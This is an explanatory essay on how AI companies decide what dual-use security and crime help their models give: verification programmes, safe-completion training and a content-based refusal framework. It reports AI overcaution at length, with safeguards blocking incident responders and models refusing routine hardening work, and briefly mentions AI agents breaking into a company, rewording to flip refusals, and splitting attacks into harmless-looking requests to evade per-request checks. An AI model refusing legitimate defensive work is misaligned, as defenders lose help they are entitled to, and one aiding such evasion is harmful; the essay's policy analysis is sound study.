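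These models made both kinds of mistake, often because they judged a request by how it looked. Jones and colleagues suggest that models should inspect the target before deciding. This would help a model tell a practice page from a hospital's website, but the hospital's own security team would still look the same to it as an intruder. The researchers concede that models can't reliably verify that someone has permission.

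In July 2026, AI companies' safeguards blocked requests from Hugging Face staff who were investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company used an open-weight model on its own computers instead and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

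Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an opinion article, argues that most organisations couldn't have switched models like this because they lack the equipment and staff. Its claim that attackers face no such penalty goes too far, since Hughes and colleagues found that refusals slowed down members of cybercrime forums. But an attacker can choose when to attack and find a suitable model beforehand, while a defender may discover in the middle of an attack that a model refuses to help.

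### What a court can find out

Some laws on dangerous instructions also depend on purpose. US federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the student intends to use it that way. A chemistry lecturer who covers explosives for a mining course commits no crime under that law, even if a student later misuses the lecture. The second condition resembles OpenAI's rule that a model should refuse once a user has revealed a plan to do harm.

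Courts can apply such a test because they examine one person at a time, usually after something has happened. Prosecutors can present messages, purchase records and witnesses, and the defence can challenge them. A model has a few seconds and the conversation, perhaps with some memory of earlier ones, so it can't find out whether the man who asked about alarms has been photographing his neighbour's house.

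The standard of proof also differs. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a model had to meet that standard before refusing, it would answer practically everyone in the worked example, including all 900 malicious claimants. A legal system can accept this because people who have the information still face the threat of punishment. That may be good enough for a shoplifting question, but when a weapon could kill thousands, a trial afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention.

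Some laws don't require proof of a bad purpose. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. This is closer to a content-based rule with an exception for good reasons. But a court can test the excuse. A journalist can produce an editor and published articles, which are harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat window.

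### Checking identity instead

Under access-based rules, developers try to obtain some of this evidence in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes in which security professionals prove who they are, and the companies' models then refuse them less. According to an earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic blocked risky work such as developing attack tools by default, but defenders could apply for an exception because such work also has legitimate defensive uses.

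The table summarises the current conditions, which come from OpenAI's help page on Daybreak and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: age 18 or over, paid plan, identity check, physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification |
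| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give their registration details |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security testing; background checks on staff |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Review in collaboration with the US government |

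The lower tiers cover defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The Red tiers add attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to a test, and Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. People outside the programmes can still use the standard models for everyday tasks, such as reviewing code and patching known flaws.

If 40% of the honest people among the million askers in the earlier example applied for verification and passed, and 2% of the malicious ones got through, 399,600 honest people and 20 malicious ones would have access. About 1 approved user in 20,000 would be malicious, compared with 1 in 334 among people who merely claimed a good purpose. But 599,400 honest people would be left without access. A stricter check would probably reduce the share of approved users who are malicious and exclude more honest people.

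Approving a user doesn't necessarily lead a model to complete many more requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, by default, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits. For users with Blue access, it completed 2.0%. Blue removed the separate filters around the model, but the model itself had learned to refuse. OpenAI therefore trained another version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0% and is available only through Red access.

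These results don't show how often Blue users are refused during ordinary defensive work, since the test consisted of requests that few of them need to make. OpenAI admits in the same announcement that its default filters can block legitimate defence. Access to its newest models is also narrower. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and refuses less only for Red users. Anthropic warns approved users that its models may still refuse permitted work.

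### What an identity check leaves open

A passport check confirms a person's identity but not their intentions. A security professional can attack a former employer, and a company can test a rival's network without permission. Both programmes allow work only on systems that users own or have permission to test, but the provider often has to take the user's word for this. Anthropic also bans requests with stated malicious intent in every tier, so a purpose-based rule still applies after verification. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

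The checks do make lying harder and riskier. A banned user can't regain access just by typing a new first sentence, and police have a name to start from. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for abuse. An investigator can then reconstruct what a verified user did, somewhat as a court would, though the harm may already have happened.

An attacker can get around this by taking over a verified account, which brings its privileges and the owner's reputation. Anthropic reported that one activist has already used stolen access keys to run attacks with AI. Physical security keys help because an attacker can't copy them remotely. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their programs' digital keys at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting long-lived keys from December 15, 2026.

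These precautions can also lock out the defender. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, someone who loses their sign-in devices has to wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key, and may lose the account permanently if they have lost their recovery keys too. Two days is a long time during a break-in. OpenAI also had to remove access from some individual Blue users after finding a technical error in its verification process. Those users had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

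Applicants also lose some privacy. They give their identity documents to an AI company, which may also retain records of their employer's security weaknesses. Hugging Face saw a privacy benefit in using its own model, because the attacker's data and the stolen passwords never left its computers. Some organisations can get exemptions from Anthropic's retention rule, but an independent researcher is unlikely to negotiate one.

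Cryptographers and security researchers are working on credentials that reveal less. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads authenticated records, such as financial or email data, and certifies a statement about them without disclosing the records. In principle, a shopkeeper could use it to prove that they receive a shop's card payments without showing anyone the accounts, although even a perfect credential would establish only that they run a shop. The researchers built a prototype and identified two new kinds of attack. Users might manipulate their records to obtain a misleading credential, and whoever chooses the model might choose one that leaks private information.

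### Who gets left out

Large companies tend to get access first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected firms, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, early use of its Claude Mythos model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). In September, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

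A good argument for starting with these companies is that billions of people use their software, so when Microsoft fixes a flaw, it also protects households that have never heard of Mythos. But households and small businesses also depend on routers, website add-ons and other products from companies with far fewer security staff.

Small testing firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, though they need more paperwork than well-known ones. A firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and show evidence of recent work. These rules exclude a criminal who applies through a newly registered company, but they also exclude a talented tester who works alone. Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers.

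Daybreak also isn't available in every region. If an applicant fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't explain the result or overrule it, so an honest applicant may never learn what to correct. Keeping the reasons secret hides mistakes as well as making the checks harder for criminals to study.

Both companies are funding wider access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source software maintainers. Subsidies remove the price barrier, but they don't help a school that has nobody to fill in the application.

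For most everyday questions, verification would take more effort than it is worth. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is reasonable for a professional who will use the access for months. A shopkeeper who wants to know how people steal razor blades would be better off reading a leaflet than applying. Householders also have no professional register to check, and confirming that someone is a householder would not rule out a burglar, since many burglars are householders.

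Verification makes most sense when an answer could do serious harm, few people need it, and those people already have credentials that someone can check. Advanced security testing meets these conditions fairly well, but advice on preventing shoplifting meets none of them.

### When even defenders don't get the answer

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

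Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described improved attacks on the cryptographic method HAWK and a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them gave other cryptographers something to study without exposing anyone's data. The December findings concern cryptography already in use, although the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

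Most defenders can act without knowing the details of a weakness. The US government has told organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that rest on different mathematics and don't share the older standards' weaknesses. A bank needs to know which systems to replace and how soon, just as Hyundai owners needed to know only about the update. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

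Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are or looking for related ones, and it may leave a hospital that can't replace everything at once unsure where to start. Other researchers may also find the same weaknesses, since the flaws have always been there and, as noted in the statement, American companies aren't the only ones doing such research. The restriction is therefore most useful for giving organisations time to make the replacement, and its value depends on how quickly they use that time.

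## What if the rule limits the detail of the answer instead?

Most people who ask a dual-use question never verify who they are, so a model usually has to respond without knowing whether the user is a shopkeeper or a thief. A content-based rule avoids this problem by giving both the same answer and leaving out whatever a thief could use. OpenAI moved some way towards such a rule in August 2025, when it trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, which are answers that are as helpful as OpenAI's safety policy allows.

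### The trouble with all or nothing

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the problem with a question about setting off fireworks. The user could be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building a bomb. A full answer risks giving exact figures to a bomber, while a refusal gives no help to someone organising a display.

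Small differences in wording can decide whether a model answers or refuses. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave o3, an OpenAI model with this kind of training, two versions of the fireworks question that asked for the same information. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 worked out the figures. The other sounded slightly more suspicious, and o3 refused. A rule that depends on tone fails to stop wrongdoers who choose their words carefully, and it turns away honest people who phrase things bluntly.

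GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the engineering version. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. This matters little to a licensed technician, who can find the figures in the manufacturer's data sheet, but more to a student without a supplier.

### How the training works

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to answer harmless requests in full, to give an overview without working detail when a topic is restricted, and to refuse with a reason and some alternatives when no part of the request is safe to answer.

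In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and two graders, which are also AI models, score them. One scores safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for none. The other scores helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering safer alternatives and explaining the refusal. The reward is

r = h × s.

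Here is how that might work for the shopkeeper who asks how people steal from shops. (The scores are invented.)

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common methods with some instructions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Common methods without instructions | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal that recommends a police leaflet | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

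The model learns to give the list but leave out the instructions. The older training based the reward on whether the model was right to refuse, so it did not encourage answers between a refusal and a fully detailed response.

Whether multiplying the scores works depends on how severely the safety grader marks down small violations. If it gave the list with some instructions 0.95 instead of 0.5, the list's reward would be 0.855, and the model would learn to include the instructions.

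OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Models used to refuse anything that closely resembled "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, for instance by giving a procedure or helping the user fix a failed attempt. In Yuan and colleagues' car theft example, a model may discuss thieves' most effective strategies, but only as a broad overview of commonly known methods, which is roughly the level of detail in the published joyriding table.

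Purpose still matters under this policy, since a user who announces a plan to hurt someone gets a refusal.

### What the comparisons found

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious prompts.

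The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions again improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety on malicious prompts stayed about the same overall but declined slightly on those about illegal activity.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

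| | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The new models' unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

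The automatic helpfulness scores are less impressive than they look. On the grader's scale of 1 to 4, a bare refusal scored 1 and general safety advice scored 2. The smaller models gained the most, more than one point, on malicious prompts, and a model could get most of that gain by adding a paragraph of advice to its refusals. The gain on dual-use prompts was small. The reviewers' preference is better evidence that people like the new answers, but the study didn't test whether a shopkeeper or a security team could use them to protect anything.

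### How later models changed the method

All the GPT-5 models used safe completions. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI credits the method with significant improvements in how the faster, non-reasoning version handled requests for illegal advice. *ALTSTEER* (2026) builds on the idea by adding explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals, without changing which requests a model refuses.

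By September 2026, OpenAI was using "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines this as the rate at which a model's responses and actions stay within policy. The measure covers only half of the original idea, because a bare refusal also passes. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra improved on both measures. The results for biology are more mixed. Astra responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use biology prompts, up from 91.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. An outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a similar trade-off. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

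OpenAI also varies the limit by account. If it considers an account higher risk, it can switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use security requests Astra would normally answer. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different amounts of detail, and not only because of what they say about themselves.

OpenAI took another approach with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful security activity as those on previous models, but a blocked user could easily retry the prompt on a less capable model. The weaker model's ability then limits the answer. This is a sensible compromise for an easy question, but it does little for a defender who needs the stronger model.

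### Five properties of a request

A company that uses safe completions still needs a way to decide which details are dangerous. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose one for computer security in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of them work at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

They start with two requests that each ask a model to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, copy them and erase the recent activity logs. Three leading models refused the request that began by stating a malicious purpose and complied with the other, although the requested actions were identical.

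OpenAI's own rule requires refusing the openly malicious version. The bigger problem is that the models complied with the other version, because routine security work seldom involves collecting passwords and erasing the evidence. One pair of requests can't show how common such mistakes are, but it shows how much a model can miss when it relies on users to state malicious intent.

Linder and colleagues suggest rating each request on five properties and ignoring what the user says about their purpose.

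- **Contribution to an attack** is the share of the attacker's work that the model would do. Checking a program for unused code contributes nothing, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit contributes a lot. If the model also finds targets and attacks them, it has done nearly everything.
- **Risk** is the harm that could follow if the user were malicious. It depends on things like how far the damage could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and how soon they would notice.
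- **Technical complexity** is the level of skill in the answer, from that of a beginner to that of someone with ten or more years in security.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve the user's security. Setting up a whole organisation's defences ranks far above fixing one narrow weakness.
- **Frequency among legitimate users** is how often defenders make such a request. They run antivirus scans all the time but almost never encrypt a computer's system files.

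The complexity of an answer affects both its risk and its benefit. An attacker gains little from a simple answer that a search engine would also provide, while a complex answer can help a small company that has no expert. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, an earlier article, draws the line at roughly what an undergraduate degree covers. Knowledge below that level is useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere. Expert knowledge is harder to find, and most people who need it work for organisations that can prove who they are.

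To develop the list, security experts looked for requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different responses. In one pair, two users ask how to make software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK and the Cyber Kill Chain classify steps in an attack, so they put both requests in the same category. But administrators do this on Windows quite often, while doing it on the network device is rarer, harder and less likely to set off an alarm.

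Frequency depends on who tends to ask, so it isn't strictly about content. It can also be misleading. Suppose that each month 20 defenders and 1 attacker make one request, while 10,000 defenders and 2,000 attackers make another. Defenders make the second request far more often, but about 17% of the people making it are attackers, compared with about 5% for the first. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of legitimate to illegitimate use may matter more than the frequency of legitimate use alone.

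### The same request under different policies

The ratings alone don't determine whether to answer, because a company still has to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Linder and colleagues illustrate this with three possible policies. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The other two use all five properties, and one is more permissive than the other.

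| Request | Permissive | Less permissive | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a company's domain name settings and suggest security improvements | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about certain network addresses | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |

The experts gave both requests a medium risk rating. The review contributes nothing to an attack and has significant defensive benefit, but the strictest policy refuses it because of the risk rating alone. Linder and colleagues say themselves that this policy would block many useful requests. (Their tables also show it refusing a request with low risk and moderate benefit, which it should allow according to their description.)

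The second request is harder to decide because a security team may want to silence false alarms from its own backup system, while an intruder may want to copy files without anyone noticing. The two more flexible policies give this request the same ratings but disagree about whether to answer it, because they set different limits on what is acceptable. Since this disagreement is visible, a company can defend its choice or change it, and it could tell a refused defender which property caused the refusal. Both are hard to do with a model that reacts to tone.

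The framework is a way to write policies, and Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three. They also don't report testing how much harm each policy would prevent or how many defenders it would turn away.

### The shopkeeper's question at three levels

The limit could also be set by level of detail, as in crime scripts, which range from a broad type of crime down to a specific track. An answer to the shopkeeper could stop at any of three similar levels.

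1. **General category.** Some people take goods without paying, some pay less than the full price, and some claim refunds they aren't owed.
2. **Type of method.** People who take goods may hide them in clothes or bags. Those who underpay may tamper with prices, and those who claim refunds may bring back stolen goods.
3. **Named tactic.** In a clothes shop, one tactic is to wear unpaid clothes out of the fitting room under one's own, so staff can count garments in and out. Another is to swap price labels, so the cashier can check that the description on the till matches the item.

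Instructions would come next, such as how to do any of this without staff noticing, and the answer stops before them.

The shopkeeper can do almost nothing with the general categories, which she already knew. The types of method might prompt her to check her refund policy. She can make specific changes right away only if the answer names the tactics.

An answer can be specific without explaining how to commit the crime. "Mugging on the subway" is a track, the most specific of Cornish's levels, yet the phrase doesn't help anyone mug a passenger. Similarly, a model can describe precisely which goods people steal, where and when they steal them, and what staff might see, without explaining the technique.

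OpenAI's wording for car theft, a broad overview of commonly known methods, doesn't separate naming a step from explaining how to perform it. A model that took "broad" literally might list only the types of method and leave out the part the shopkeeper needs. A better rule would let the model name a step in any amount of detail and limit only how far it explains how to perform it.

### Does prevention need the missing detail?

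Cornish argues that prevention has to be specific and rest on familiarity with how offenders work. This is the main objection to limiting detail, because if he is right, the rule may remove what makes the advice useful.

For many measures, though, defenders only need to know that a step exists. A cashier who compares an item with the description on the till doesn't need to know how the thief moved the label. A shop that asks for a receipt before giving a refund can stop some fraud without knowing where the goods came from. Cornish himself allowed an exception for simple barriers.

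How much a partial answer is worth depends on how much of the benefit survives the cut. Suppose 1 in 50 people who ask a question is a misuser, a full answer is worth 10 to each honest user, and it lets each misuser do 1,000 of extra harm. (The units don't matter, and the figures are invented.) Per person who asks, the full answer is worth

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2,

so refusing, which is worth 0, would be better. If an answer without instructions keeps 8 of the benefit and only 100 of the harm, it is worth 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.84, and it beats both alternatives. That is plausible for shoplifting. But if the honest user needs the instructions, the same cut might leave only 0.5 of the benefit. The partial answer is then worth 0.98 × 0.5 − 2 = −1.51, and the model would do better to refuse.

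The model also needs to tell the user when it has left something out. GPT-5 did this in the fireworks example, and its training rewards it for being open about refusals. Without that notice, a shopkeeper may think a shortened list is complete, and protect the fitting rooms but overlook the refund desk.

### Where an outline isn't enough

Malware analysis, the study of malicious software, is one kind of defensive work that needs the detail. After an attack by a program that steals passwords, the analyst has to find out which passwords it took, where it sent them and what it changed on the computer. If the company knows only that the program steals passwords, it can't be sure that it has removed the intruder.

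The answer seems safer in such a case because the user already has the harmful code, just as users already have the restricted material that OpenAI lets its models translate. But the same full explanation could also help someone who has bought a malicious program to repair or adapt it.

Testing one's own systems is another exception. A company that learns of a dozen flaws on the same day needs to know which ones an attacker could use against it. Often the surest way to find out is to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attack works, and run it against a copy of the system. The company can't learn this from an overview of how such attacks usually work.

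Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the public version of Astra can review code and fix flaws but refuses to write these exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The same access raised its success at finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100%. In this case, verified access can restore most of what the general limit removes, though even with it Astra completed only 3.5% of requests in the test of more advanced attack work.

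OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that at launch the safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wants and might slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Cisco Talos points out that after each refusal, an analyst has to go back to doing the task by hand and loses time during an attack. An answer that leaves out the decisive detail has much the same effect.

Timing makes the choice harder. Irregular's earlier article suggests that a model might refuse to write exploits for flaws published very recently but help with older ones that most owners should have patched. This rule would protect people who are slow to update. But the model would also refuse to help a hospital that wants to test a temporary block in the first week, when it has no patch it can install.

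These exceptions don't explain most of the refusals defenders have met. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused requests about system hardening even more often than those about malware. Yet much hardening is closing things off, which takes little knowledge of how an attacker would get through, so a sensible limit on detail should have made those requests some of the easiest to answer.

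### Ratings, sequences and actions

Applying a content-based rule requires someone to judge the content, and experts don't always agree. Linder and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether one technique for extracting data from a Windows file required the skill of an apprentice or a more experienced practitioner. They had only minor disagreements about how much a request contributes to an attack. Their estimates of frequency were much more subjective because each expert relied on the places where they had worked. The researchers recommend combining several experts' ratings and estimating frequency from collected data.

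Experts can't rate millions of requests a day, so a company would need software to do it. Linder and colleagues haven't built any, but they suggest training it on the experts' ratings, in which case it could learn their mistakes too. Users might also find wordings that make a dangerous request look ordinary. Irregular's summary of the work, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, describes three levels for each property, whereas the full framework has four or five. With fewer levels, raters would probably agree more often, but they would also give the same rating to more requests that differ.

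The framework also rates one request at a time, so it can miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. Linder and colleagues cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 as a case where safeguards on single requests weren't enough. They want companies to combine ratings like theirs with systems that review a user's whole history. OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk across whole operations and campaigns, since users can combine permitted steps from different sessions and accounts.

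A limit on explanation is also less effective when the model can act. A chatbot that names a tactic without explaining it leaves the thief to work out the rest. An agent with access to a computer can carry out the steps itself, so the user doesn't need the explanation. Linder and colleagues' framework can give the same ratings to a request for guidance and a request to do the job. They suggest adding this distinction as another property, so that a company could allow one and forbid the other. OpenAI's tests of Astra already check its actions as well as its final answers.
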